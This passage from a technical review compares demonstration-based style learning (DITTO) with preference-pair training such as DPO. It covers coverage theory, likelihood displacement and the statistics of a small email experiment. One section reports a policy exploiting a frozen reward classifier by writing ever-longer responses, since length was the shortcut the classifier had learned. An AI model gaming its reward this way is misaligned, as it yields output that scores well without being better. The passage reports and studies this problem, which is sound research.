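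They take this to mean that DITTO should beat the demonstrator if its policy ends up closer to the best policy than to the reference. This assumes that $\beta$ is small and that the best policy scores above the demonstrations even after its penalty.

The proof uses the fact that any policy falls short of the best score by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. Combining this with the definition of $\mathcal{J}$ gives

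$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[r] = \mathcal{J}(\pi^*) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{\pi}\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{\pi}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Substituting this into "$\hat{\pi}$ earns more than the demonstrations" and rearranging gives the lemma's condition, so the condition and the conclusion are the same statement. The lemma is true, but it applies equally to a policy trained with SFT or picked at random, and it gives no reason to expect DITTO to meet the condition. In the example with two replies, the left side is 0.165. For the model that settles at 79%, the right side is 0.176, so the condition fails, as it must for a model that does worse than the person.

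The lemma also seems to clash with Shaikh and colleagues' definition of the expert, which rules out any better policy. The lemma can still hold in two ways. A few demonstrations may happen to fall below the expert's usual standard, and a model could then beat those texts without beating the expert. Or we can drop the definition and accept that people often write worse than they would like to, in which case a model can beat the person in the example, who writes a dull reply one time in five.

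DITTO could outperform this person by comparing the person's replies with its older samples. If those samples come from a model that writes the good reply half the time, the comparisons give four correct labels for every wrong one, however good the current model is. If all the older samples are of this kind, then with DITTO's usual mix of pairs the model settles at about 92% good replies, compared with the person's 80%. The right side of the lemma's condition is then about 0.05, so the condition holds. Similarly, in earlier research that Shaikh and colleagues build on, learners given ranked demonstrations outperformed the demonstrators.

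But the calculation would be the same if the replies differed only in whether they used slang. Someone who used slang in 80% of replies would get a model that used it in 92%, which is closer to caricature than improvement. Training exaggerates whatever separates the person from the older models, which helps only if that difference is what makes the writing good.

The effect should also shrink over the rounds as the older samples improve. The intermodel pairs depend on each round improving on the last, which is not guaranteed, as the 3.4% dip at the second iteration shows.

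The DITTO experiments do not settle whether the method can write better than its demonstrators. The benchmarks score similarity to the author, so better writing would score lower if it differed from the author's. The 16 participants compared the methods' emails with each other, but not with emails they had written themselves.

### Thousands of demonstrations

Most related methods have used far more demonstrations. SPIN trains the policy directly, as DITTO does. Zeng and colleagues tested inverse reinforcement learning, which keeps the reward as a separate network and alternates between updating it and updating the policy. This requires more memory and sampling, but they expect it to work better on text unlike the training data. Sun and van der Schaar also learn a separate reward, and use it to pick the best of many samples from a model already trained with SFT.

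*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduced PARED, which restricts the reward to eight named features of a response. These include its length, its topics, and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | Demonstrations | SFT | With the method | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 7 per author | 65.3% | 77.1% | Win rate against all other methods |
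| PARED after SFT | 500 | 57.9% | 65.5% | Win rate against the starting model |
| PARED after SFT | 4,000 | 79.0% | 85.8% | Win rate against the starting model |
| Best of many samples, harmless replies | 25,600 | 17.6% | 67.7% | Head-to-head wins, the rest ties |
| Best of many samples, helpful replies | 42,700 | 2.9% | 93.2% | Head-to-head wins, the rest ties |
| SPIN | 50,000 | 58.14 | 63.16 | Average of six benchmarks |
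| Inverse RL, two iterations | From a set of 774,000 | 5.37 | 6.60 | MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation |

Only the DITTO result concerns a handful of examples. The other results show that demonstrations can still be useful after SFT, but not that seven would be enough. The measures differ too much to rank the methods. Sun and van der Schaar's large margins also come partly from extra computation, since their method chooses among many samples while the SFT model generates only one.

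In every row except DITTO's, another language model wrote the demonstrations: GPT-4 for Sun and van der Schaar, GPT-5.1 for PARED, and other OpenAI models for SPIN and the inverse reinforcement learning test. Those methods mostly transfer general abilities from a stronger model to a weaker one, which is a different task from learning one person's habits.

SPIN provides the clearest evidence that the gain does not come from longer training. Chen and colleagues started with a model already trained on the same data, and further passes of SFT improved it by no more than 1%. The first iteration of SPIN raised its average score by 2.66 points and the second by 1.32. Training longer within the first iteration could not match drawing new samples for a second. The SPIN runs also carried over samples from the previous iteration, a form of replay, although Shaikh and colleagues describe SPIN as lacking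 it.

Repeating the process does not always help. When Zeng and colleagues ran SPIN, the model's MT-Bench score rose from 5.37 to 6.16 after one iteration, then fell to 3.29 after the second. The model trained with inverse reinforcement learning kept improving, from 6.33 to 6.60. Chen and colleagues saw no such drop over four iterations of SPIN, so the method may be sensitive to its settings.

### When the classifier learns the wrong difference

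A reward that separates demonstrations from samples may reflect where a text came from rather than how good it is. Sun and van der Schaar warn that if GPT-4 writes the demonstrations and a small model writes the samples, a classifier can tell them apart by verb choice or formatting. A policy trained on that reward could adopt the formatting without becoming more helpful.

One solution is to train the classifier only on samples from models. SFT on the demonstrations produces a new model, and the classifier learns to prefer that model's samples to the starting model's. The two models share most of their quirks, so the remaining differences are more likely to matter. Used as a reward, this classifier selected better responses than classifiers trained on the demonstrations themselves. It also did about as well as a reward learned from preference pairs, winning more often on harmlessness and slightly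 less often on helpfulness.

DITTO compares demonstrations directly with samples from a model that has been through SFT, which is the comparison Sun and van der Schaar advise against most strongly. This is less of a problem when the goal is to sound like one particular person. Even so, some features of the demonstrations are unwanted. If all seven demonstrations are short, DITTO can't distinguish an author who likes short emails from one who was in a hurry.

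PARED's named features make this kind of failure visible. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues trained the classifier once and then froze it. It had learned that the demonstrations tended to be longer than the model's responses, so the policy earned more reward by writing longer responses. Its average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier almost always rated the policy's responses above the demonstrations.

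Retraining the classifier on recent samples kept responses near 648 tokens and raised the win rate against the starting model from 58.1% to 85.8%. When the researchers removed length from the features, retraining made almost no difference (84.6% versus 83.7%). Fresh samples therefore seem to matter most when the reward contains a shortcut that the policy can exploit. DITTO's implicit reward probably contains many such shortcuts, because it can respond to any pattern in the text.

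The same study tested DPO with demonstrations as winners and saved model responses as losers, which is close to DITTO without fresh samples. Applied to the starting model with 4,000 demonstrations, it won 46.9% of comparisons, no better than no training. Applied after SFT, it won 82.0%, against 79.0% for SFT alone, a difference that could be due to chance. These results support DITTO's choice to begin with SFT and agree with its finding that samples drawn only at the start add little.

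PARED's advantage over SFT calls for some caution because PARED also uses scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which SFT never receives. Training the starting model on those scores alone, without demonstrations, gave a win rate of 72.4%. After SFT, training on the scores alone reduced the win rate to 73.8%, while PARED raised it to 85.8%, so the demonstrations clearly contributed. With a different model, Gemma 3, the order reversed after SFT, and the scores alone reached 75.9% while PARED reached only 61.8%.

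### A model that teaches itself

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains on the model's own samples without treating them as the losing responses in preference pairs. The same model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only the prompt and writes a response. The teacher sees the prompt and a demonstration of how to answer it, and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Afterward, the student should behave as if it had seen a demonstration.

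This too has an implicit reward. With $c$ for the demonstration and $\pi_k$ for the current student, it is

$$r(x,y,c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

A word gets a positive reward if the demonstration makes the model more likely to use it. If the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.1, the reward is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. Training can therefore make the good parts of a sample more likely and the bad parts less likely. DITTO instead labels the whole response, so a good sentence in a losing email is also labelled as losing.

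*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses the same arrangement but replaces the demonstration with a reference solution. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this approach is appealing because a model can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can write one, especially when given extra information.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that training the student on the teacher's responses works substantially worse than correcting the student's own responses. The direction of the KL divergence may matter less than which model generates the samples. Shenfeld and colleagues' theory calls for reverse KL, but they got their best results with forward KL, the direction SFT uses, on the student's samples.

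The method needs a good teacher. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model that Shenfeld and colleagues used solved 42% of problems alone and 100% when shown a demonstration. The 100% is less impressive than it sounds because each demonstration answered the same problem the teacher was solving, but the 50 lines of reasoning the researchers checked by hand were sound. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than the SFT model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. In their experiments on new skills and new facts, models trained with self-distillation learned more and forgot less than those trained with SFT.

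Less forgetting would help DITTO, whose training can badly damage a model's programming ability. But Shenfeld and colleagues tested science questions, tool use, medical reasoning and recent news, with a demonstration for every training prompt, and did not test writing style. Style may be harder to teach by self-distillation. Mistral did worse on the author benchmarks with seven texts in its prompt than after SFT on the same texts, which suggests that it picks up little of an author's voice from examples in its prompt. A teacher given the author's reply to the exact prompt might do better, but it might just repeat that reply, and the student would then learn little that carries over to the next email.

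## Why samples from the starting model miss the demonstrated behaviour

In standard preference training, the starting model writes both responses, so the labels can only rank responses that model produces. If the model never ends an email with "mmmm-kay", no choice between its emails can favour that ending.

Suppose a trait appears in 1 of every 10,000 responses. Five hundred pairs contain 1,000 responses, so the chance that the trait appears at least once is $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 10%. For a 95% chance, the person would have to judge about 15,000 pairs, which would take about 235 hours at the faster of the two judging speeds given earlier. Only a few of the resulting labels would probably involve the trait, and each of those would also reflect every other difference between the two responses.

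A rare combination of common traits is less of a problem than a trait that is *out of distribution*, meaning that the model almost never produces it. If three independent traits each appear in 5% of responses, all three appear together in only 1 of 8,000. But each trait appears in about 50 of the 1,000 responses, so the person can reward them separately, and the model may learn to combine them.

### Where the DPO gradient acts

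Training adjusts a model's parameters by following the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction of steepest increase, and moving the opposite way. For DPO the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big\{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\}\Big]$$

where $m$ is the pair's current margin, $\beta\{\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)\}$. The reference model affects only the weight $\sigma(-m)$, because its own probabilities are fixed. Each step pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down. No other response appears in the formula.

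To see how this affects unseen text, imagine a model that keeps a separate score for every possible response and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. A DPO step raises the winner's score, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves every other score unchanged. Suppose the winner starts with a probability of 1%, the loser with 30% and all other text with 69%, and training raises the winner's score by 1 and lowers the loser's by 1.

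| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 1% | 3.3% |
| Loser | 30% | 13.3% |
| Everything else | 69% | 83.4% |

Most of the probability that the rejected response loses goes to texts nobody has judged. These texts each become 21% more likely, whether they are excellent or nonsense, because their scores have not changed relative to each other.

A real language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so an update on one pair also changes the scores of text outside that pair. Preference pairs can teach the model to favour one unseen response over another only through this generalisation. For instance, a model might learn to write very informal emails from choices between mildly informal ones. The labels would indicate that its emails should be more informal, but not by how much.

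### An example with numbers

The difference between direction and distance is easiest to see when each response is a single number. Say the person wants numbers from $N(5,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, while the starting model produces numbers from $N(0,1)$. The learner knows the standard deviation and has to find the mean. Given two numbers, the person always prefers the one closer to 5, because it is more likely under $N(5,1)$.

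Each choice shows whether the target mean is above or below the pair's midpoint. If the person prefers 1.8 to 0.4, the mean must be above 1.1. Midpoints of pairs from the starting model have a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the highest of 500 midpoints is usually around 2.1. The person always prefers the larger number, so the labels show only that the mean is above roughly 2.1, and they would almost certainly have been the same for a target mean of 3 or 50.

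More pairs help very little, since even a million would raise the lower bound only to about 3.4. To get an upper bound as well, the person would need a pair with a midpoint above 5, and only about one pair in a trillion has one.

DPO would not stop at 5 either. If training can change only the model's mean $\theta$, the log-probability of a number $y$ changes by $\theta y - \theta^2/2$, and the margin for a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ is $\beta\theta(y_w - y_l)$. Since the winner is always the larger number, the loss keeps falling however large $\theta$ gets, so the final mean depends on when training stops.

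Four demonstrations, each a draw from the target, do much better. Their average has a standard error of 0.5, so it is within about 1 of the true mean 95% of the time.

Pairs can do better still when both numbers come from the target. The midpoints then cluster just below and just above 5, and 500 choices locate the mean within about 0.01. The numbers would be useful even without the choices, because the average of 1,000 draws from the target is within about 0.06 of the mean.

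Nobody can sample from the target before training a model to match it, but the person can move the model toward it in stages. Suppose they judge 125 pairs, move the model's mean up to the highest midpoint known to be below the target, and repeat until they have used all 500 labels. The model's mean goes from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.6, then close to 5, and the person can use the last 125 pairs to locate the target within about 0.05.

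| Labels | Source of the numbers | What they establish about the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 500 pairs | Starting model | Above about 2.1 |
| 4 demonstrations | Target | Within about 1 |
| 500 pairs in four rounds | Model as it improves | Within about 0.05 |
| 500 pairs | Target | Within about 0.01 |

Three of these rows use the same number of the same kind of label, yet their results range from a loose lower bound to a value to two decimal places. The source of the pairs can therefore matter more than whether the person gives demonstrations or preferences.

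The example depends on the person never making a mistake. If they instead followed the Bradley–Terry model, with the log-probability under the target as the reward, they would sometimes choose wrongly between close numbers, and less often the farther away the target was. In 500 pairs from the starting model, they would make nearly 50 mistakes with a target of 4, about 40 with a target of 5 and just over 30 with a target of 6. A learner who knew exactly how such mistakes arise could use them to locate the mean within about 1, as accurately as from the four demonstrations. But the learner would already have to know how careful the person is, because a more careful person with a nearer target would make about as many mistakes as a less careful person with a farther one.

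### How labels can speed up estimation

The last row of the table reflects a general result. The error of an average falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. When choices between pairs from the target are error-free, the mean must lie between the nearest midpoints on either side of it. Doubling the number of pairs brings these midpoints about twice as close, so the error falls as $1/n$.

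Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, proved that this faster rate holds for a class of continuous distributions that includes the normal. They also proved that no method can improve on $1/n$, apart from factors that depend on the problem and its number of dimensions. Their proof requires several conditions:

- Both responses in each pair come from the target distribution, and the person prefers the likelier one without error.
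- Any wrong value of the parameters would get some of the choices wrong. This fails for the exponential distribution, where the smaller number is always likelier, so the choices reveal nothing.
- Some pairs are informative about every direction in which the parameters could be wrong, and pairs that come close to ruling out the true value are common enough.
- The choices rule out at least as much as a linear approximation to them would.

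The first condition is the furthest from practice. Jourdan and colleagues call it "unrealistic" for preferences collected in advance, but justify it as the end point of repeated rounds in which people judge the latest model's outputs. When the labels contain errors, modelled as Bradley–Terry noise, the rate returns to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In their simulations, an estimator that used noisy preferences did worse than one that ignored the preferences.

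How much preferences help also depends on how many things there are to learn. For a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, the error falls roughly as $d^{3/2}/n$ with preferences and as $\sqrt{d/n}$ with draws alone. Ignoring constants, preferences give the smaller error only when $n$ exceeds $d^2$, so 500 pairs would be enough for about 22 dimensions. A person's writing probably varies in more ways than that. The theory also leaves the discrete case open, and text is discrete.

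*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) extends the result to labels that mark each response as good or bad. A response is good if its probability under the target is above a fixed threshold. The error again falls as $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, and for normal distributions the good responses alone are enough. If the threshold is unknown, pairing each good response with a bad one turns the labels into preferences, which preserves the faster rate for normal distributions.

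Neither kind of label is always more informative. With exponential distributions, verdicts locate the parameter but preferences give no information about it. Jourdan and Flammarion also give an example of the reverse.

The numbers example shows why the two can differ. Suppose "good" means within 1 of the target mean, and the person gives a verdict on each of 1,000 numbers from the starting model. All of them are almost certainly bad. The largest is about 3.2 and the smallest about −3.2, so the mean must be above 4.2 or below −4.2. Preferences on the same numbers reveal that the mean is positive, but put it only above 2.1, because a comparison can't show that both responses are far from what the person wants.

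### Coverage

*Coverage* is how much probability the source of the training responses gives to the wanted responses. Theorists usually measure it by the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ and ask whether this ratio always stays below some constant $C$. In the numbers example, the target gives the number 5 about 270,000 times the probability density that the starting model does. The ratio keeps growing for larger numbers, so no such constant exists.

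Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *The Importance of Online Data* to compare DPO with RLHF. They assumed that DPO had learned the person's rewards with a small average squared error, $\varepsilon$, on responses like those the reference model produces. If the ratio is at most $C$ for every possible policy, DPO's score on the RLHF objective falls short of the best possible score by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

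Without that limit, there is no guarantee. Song and colleagues prove this using a case like Zeng and colleagues' earlier one, with a third response that the reference model never produces. Even if DPO's rewards for the other two responses are almost exactly right, the policy can give the third some probability. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model, and therefore the penalty, is then infinite.

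RLHF needs a weaker condition than DPO. If the reward model's outputs are bounded, the penalty keeps the policy within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model, so the ratio needs a limit only for policies within that distance. RLHF can keep the policy this close because it measures the penalty on fresh samples from the policy, whereas DPO uses only the responses in its training pairs.

A real language model gives every text some probability, so the ratio is always finite, although it can be enormous. RLHF's main advantage here is that it discourages the model from drifting into strange text. But its reward model learns from the same labels as DPO, so in the numbers example it would be no more accurate than DPO beyond 2.1.

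Song and colleagues tested the protective effect by adding to DPO a KL penalty on fresh samples, which needs no further labels. The penalty raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate on summaries of Reddit posts from 44.4% to 50.5%, and lowered its KL divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49.

Song and colleagues also showed when a model can learn to give a good response that appears in none of the pairs. Their simulation had 100 possible responses, described by 16 shared features. The labels covered only 50 of them, and the best response was among the other 50. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised its probability while lowering that of the preferred responses in the data, because both could learn from the labels which features the person valued. When the shared features were removed, DPO raised the probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality, just as in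 the model with a separate score for each response.

Labelling new samples from the updated model can improve coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proved that in the worst case, any method restricted to pairs from the starting model has an error of at least about $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is now a related measure of coverage. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels. If the person instead judges samples from the updated model after each round of DPO, each round can shrink the error by a constant factor, because the new samples are closer to the target and their labels are more informative. This happened over the four rounds in the numbers example.

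The first batch still has to be large enough to teach the model something, and the size required also grows with $C$. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, any method that begins by sampling from the starting model needs about as many samples as the coverage ratio to find the best response. The numbers example avoids this worst case because a choice between two small numbers gives information about all larger ones, but a choice between two stiff emails may give much less information about a playful one. Someone who writes a playful email as a demonstration doesn't have to find one among the model's samples.

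### When the winner becomes less likely

Preference training often lowers the probability of both the winners and the losers, as in outcome B of the earlier one-pair example. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. Whether it does harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability.

The simplest experiment used DPO to train a model on one prompt, a statement to which the model replied with a single token. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over separate runs on ten prompts. Much of that probability moved to "Yes".

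Razin and colleagues trace this to how the model represents tokens. A token's score depends on how well its vector lines up with the model's internal state. DPO pushes that state along the winner's vector minus the loser's. When the two are "No" and "Never", the subtraction removes much of their shared negative meaning. The tokens that line up best with what remains gain the most, and these can include "Yes".

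For longer responses they derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the winner and the loser, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. A higher score means a more similar pair. Models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, with a different range of scores in each group. The winners' log-probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the size of the drop.

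Similar pairs are common when one model writes both responses. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two replies to each unsafe request, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were already refusals, so a separate reward model chose the preferred one. After training, the model refused only 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%.

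Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term for the winning responses also prevented it, but increased refusals less than the filtering did.

For someone teaching a personal style, this cancellation is a problem even if displacement does no harm. If two emails open with the same sentence, its tokens have the same gradient in both, and the gradients cancel exactly. The person can choose the better of two stiff emails hundreds of times without directly discouraging the stiffness they share. When a demonstration is paired with a model's sample, the two differ in the features the person wants to change.

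Researchers have since disagreed about whether to prevent displacement. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) showed in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only to the probabilities of responses in the training pairs. If some response outside the pairs has at least as high a reward as any inside them, the best policy under that objective gives every response in the pairs, including the preferred ones, at most 37% of its original probability.

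That condition almost certainly holds when the starting model's samples all miss what the person wants. Pipano and colleagues propose a different penalty, which gets stronger as the winner's probability falls. They report less displacement and performance comparable to DPO's. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), adding an SFT term also largely stops the decline.

For tasks with few correct answers, it makes sense to keep the winner's probability high. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at maths and reasoning, where displacement can take probability away from the correct answer. But when neither sample sounds like the person, both have to become less likely for the model to improve, as they did in Song and colleagues' simulation with shared features. An SFT term on the winner would then encourage the model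 to imitate its own writing, whereas SFT on a demonstration encourages it to imitate the person.

### A cold start on maths problems

Pairs can fail even when they contain the desired behaviour. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. They wanted Llama 3.1 8B, which had only been pretrained, to solve each problem in numbered steps and end with the answer alone on a line. Training it with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs improved its accuracy only modestly, which they call the *cold-start problem*. When they first used less than 10% of the same budget for SFT examples, performance rose by 15–20%.

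The responses in the pairs came from a copy of the pretrained-only model that had already been through SFT on 1,000 worked solutions, and GPT-4o scored them for correctness and format. The pairs therefore contained many examples of the numbered steps, but the rejected responses probably used them almost as often as the preferred ones. If so, much of the training signal for the format cancelled in the gradient, and the pretrained-only model was trained mostly on the difference between better and worse solutions in a format it had not yet learned.

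Raghavendra and colleagues give a different explanation, that DPO penalises the model for moving so far from its usual way of answering. They tested this by lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty. Accuracy improved only slightly, so the penalty is unlikely to be the whole problem.

They also read 50 of each model's responses by hand. The pretrained-only model often gave just a word or phrase, even when instructed to give steps. DPO alone produced more responses with several steps, but they didn't follow the required format and were hardly more accurate. SFT on 1,000 examples followed by DPO on 9,000 pairs fixed the format and substantially improved accuracy. The average lengths of these responses show a similar pattern.

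| Training | Average length in characters |
|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 289 |
| 10,000 pairs | 568 |
| 1,000 SFT examples | 426 |
| 1,000 SFT examples, then 9,000 pairs | 446 |
| Solutions in the training data | 457 |

When trained on pairs alone, the model wrote solutions longer than the training solutions, often by rambling. It had learned to write more but not what length to stop at, much like the mean that rises past 5 in the numbers example.

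This result may apply less strongly to writing style. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a little SFT improved instruction following more gradually than maths. With enough pairs, DPO alone also improved the larger models at following instructions and summarising. The instruction-following model that Shaikh and colleagues used could already write a basic email, so it only had to learn how one person writes.

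On one of the maths problems, SFT alone got the model to lay out its working but not to reach the right answer. Two pairs of heels, one at $33 and the other at twice that, together cost $5 less than a pair of boots, and the model has to find the price of the boots. The pretrained-only model answered $200 with no working. After DPO alone, it began to set up an equation and then kept repeating the same line. After SFT alone, it laid out the steps correctly and found that the heels cost $99, but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it and answered $94. After SFT and then DPO, it used the same steps, added the $5 and correctly answered $104.

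## The direct test: four demonstrations against 500 preference pairs

Shaikh and colleagues compared demonstrations with preference pairs in a small experiment that they call a "preliminary approximation". One author wrote four emails and picked the better output in each of 500 pairs generated by the starting model, Mistral Instruct 7B. The researchers then trained one model on the emails with DITTO, and others with DPO on between zero and 500 of the preference pairs.

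The DPO side had two arms, which differed in where the pairs came from. In the *starting-model arm*, Mistral Instruct wrote both outputs in every pair. In the *fine-tuned arm*, the outputs came from a copy of Mistral Instruct that had been trained on the four emails with SFT. To calculate a win rate, the researchers compared outputs from a DPO model with outputs from the DITTO model in 20 pairs.

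In the starting-model arm, even 500 preference pairs brought no improvement relative to DITTO. In the fine-tuned arm, DPO approached DITTO only with many pairs and needed more than 500 to match it.

DPO changes nothing without preference pairs, so the two curves start from different models. The starting-model arm begins with the public release of Mistral Instruct, and the fine-tuned arm presumably begins with the model after plain SFT on the four emails.

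### The four emails

The author wrote two answers to each of two prompts. The first prompt was for an email telling lab mates about an ice cream social that weekend, and both answers are loud and jokey. In one, the author promises "EYE SCREAM" and complains about the heat. The other starts with a mock-urgent warning in capitals and ends with "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone". The second prompt was for an email telling students that there would be no seminar the following week, and both answers are brief and plain. The shorter one is 23 words long, including the greeting and signature. The four emails total about 170 words.

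Shaikh and colleagues attribute the failure of the starting-model arm to its pairs being out of distribution relative to the demonstrations. They don't support this with a direct measurement, such as the log-probability of the emails under the starting model. The explanation fits the ice cream emails better than the seminar ones. A general-purpose model is very unlikely to write "EYE SCREAM", but a short reminder that begins "Hi everyone!" is close to what it might write anyway. If poor coverage caused the failure, DPO should have done better on plain notices than on jokey invitations. Separate win rates for the two would test this.

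The seminar emails also get the week wrong. The prompt is about *next* week's seminar, but both emails say there won't be one *this* week. DITTO still treats the author's version as the winner, so a sample that cancelled the correct seminar would enter training as the loser. This is a real case of the mislabelled pairs discussed earlier, and it affects half of the demonstrations. A judge who looked only at style would not penalise a model for learning the mistake.

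### What each arm compares

Only the starting-model arm compares demonstrations with preferences. In that arm, one model learned only from four demonstration emails, and the other only from preference judgements, up to 500 of them.

In the fine-tuned arm, both models learned from the emails. At the largest budget, the DPO model had 504 labels, made up of the same four demonstrations that DITTO had and 500 judgements from a person. DITTO added only the pairs it builds automatically. This arm therefore tests whether a person's judgements add more to SFT than DITTO's automatic comparisons do, and in the reported result the 500 judgements added less.

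That is surprising, because the automatic pairs may not have outnumbered the 500 preference pairs. With the settings from the main experiments, DITTO would draw 10 samples for each of the four emails in each of four rounds, giving 160 pairs in which an email is preferred to a sample.

A likelier explanation is that DITTO keeps drawing new samples as the model trains. Without this resampling, DITTO did little better than plain SFT in the tests on student authors. Shaikh and colleagues do not report redrawing pairs for either DPO arm. If all the pairs in the fine-tuned arm came from one fixed model, DPO lacked the resampling that seems to account for most of DITTO's advantage over SFT, and the result may have little to do with the type of label.

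It is also unclear which model DPO started from in the fine-tuned arm. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the emails before sampling the pairs, which suggests that DPO continued from this fine-tuned model. If DPO started from the original Mistral Instruct instead, that model was trained on another model's outputs. Thinking Machines, an AI company, warns against this in its guide to DPO because a sharp mismatch between the model and the pairs leads to strange behaviour. It recommends starting from a model that already produces text similar to the pairs, either by doing a little SFT first or by collecting the pairs from the model itself.

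The starting-model arm fully meets the guide's condition that the pairs resemble what the model writes now, since its pairs came from the model that DPO trained. But the pairs seem not to have resembled what the person wants, which the condition does not ensure.

In their introduction, Shaikh and colleagues call DITTO "an order of magnitude more sample-efficient" than pairwise preferences. That factor of ten is far below the experiment's ratio of 125 pairs per email. The smaller claim is easier to defend, because it would still hold if writing an email took as much effort as 12 judgements. Neither figure is a measured ratio, because DPO never matched DITTO's performance.

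### What 20 comparisons can show

Suppose a DPO model wins 10 of its 20 comparisons with DITTO. The 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 30% to 70%, so DITTO could be much better, much worse or the same. If the DPO model wins 8 of 20, the interval runs from 22% to 61%, so the DPO model could still be the better one.

DITTO would have to win at least 15 of the 20 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The chance of that depends on how much better DITTO really is.

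| DITTO's true win rate | Chance that it wins at least 15 of 20 | Comparisons needed for an 80% chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | About 200 |
| 70% | 42% | About 50 |
| 80% | 80% | About 20 |
| 90% | 99% | About 12 |

The experiment could therefore detect a very large advantage but would usually miss a moderate one. This matters much more for the fine-tuned arm, because "more than 500 pairs" is a claim about where a rising curve crosses 50%, and 20 comparisons are too few to locate that point well. If DPO had exactly matched DITTO at 500 pairs, it would still have had a 41% chance of winning 9 or fewer of the 20 comparisons and appearing to fall short. Random error also affects the shape of the curve, since near 50% the difference in win rate between two neighbouring budgets has a standard deviation of about 16 points even if the extra pairs change nothing.

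The result for the starting-model arm is more reliable. If a model wins none of 20 comparisons, its true win rate is probably below 17%, and a win rate that stays low across several budgets is stronger evidence than a low win rate at any one of them.

These calculations assume that the 20 comparisons are independent, which they may not be. If ten use one prompt and ten use another, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the 20 comparisons carry about as much information as 10 or 11 independent ones, and the interval around an even result widens to roughly 24% to 76%. Even the wider interval covers only chance variation in the outputs of two particular trained models. Training again with a different random seed could give a better or worse model, and Shaikh and colleagues mention no repeated runs for this experiment, although they averaged three runs for the benchmarks.

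### Progress that the win rate would miss

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that only some form of win rate can evaluate a generative model in a way that respects both the preferences in the data and how common each kind of response is. But a win rate depends on the opponent, and the opponent here was DITTO, which was probably far better than the untrained model.

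When a model is far behind its opponent, it can improve a lot without winning much more often. Suppose a DPO model's emails earn a reward 4 below DITTO's, and training narrows the gap to 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the improved version would beat the earlier one 73% of the time, but its win rate against DITTO would rise only from 1.8% to 4.7%. In 20 comparisons, that is an increase from 0.4 expected wins to 0.9, which is too small to see on a graph.

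A flat curve against DITTO shows that 500 judgements did not bring the model near the author's style, but the model may still have made real progress towards it. Comparing each DPO model with Mistral Instruct as well would show whether it had, and would need only a few more outputs from existing models.

### The judge and the annotator

Shaikh and colleagues do not report who judged the 20 comparisons. GPT-4 was the judge in their benchmarks, and the people who had written the demonstrations were the judges in the study with 16 participants.

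If the same author wrote the emails, labelled the pairs and judged the results, the judge had a stake in the outcome. Hiding the names of the methods would help less than usual, because someone who has spent months reading DITTO's outputs may recognise them. If GPT-4 was the judge, there was no such conflict of interest, but the result depends on how accurately GPT-4 can identify one person's style in very short emails.

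The labelling raises a similar problem. Shaikh and colleagues describe one set of 500 judged pairs, all sampled from the starting model. The fine-tuned arm also needed judgements on a different model's outputs, but they do not report who made them or whether the same author judged several hundred more pairs.

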